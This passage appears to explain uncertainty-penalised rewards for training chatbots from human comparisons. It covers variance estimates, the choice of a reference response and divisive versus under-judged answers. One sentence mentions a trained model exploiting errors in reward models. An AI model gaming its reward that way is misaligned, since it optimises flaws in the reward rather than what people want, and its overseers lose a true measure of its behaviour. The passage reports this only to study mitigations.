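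The paper is purely theoretical, though it cites experiments in which cautiously averaging several reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors. The formula also requires a reliable variance estimate, and with only five reward models the estimate is typically off by about 71%. A hierarchical model provides a posterior variance directly, but that variance can be too small if the model is wrong. Rewarding uncertainty is also defensible. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem does so, giving m + v/(2κ).

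Comparisons determine only differences in utility, so the cautious choice can also depend on which response the analyst uses as the reference, with a utility of zero. Suppose B's utility exceeds A's by 0.3, with a posterior variance of 1, and κ is 1. If A is the reference, B's cautious reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and A wins. If B is the reference, A's cautious reward is −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, and B wins. The analyst therefore has to choose the reference deliberately. The starting chatbot's usual response is a sensible choice, because caution then means changing the chatbot's behaviour only when there is good evidence for the change.

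The choice of variance in the formula also matters. Penalising the between-annotator variance τ² steers the chatbot away from divisive responses, much as the low-quantile method of Siththaranjan and colleagues does, whereas penalising the posterior variance of the mean steers it away from responses that too few people have judged.
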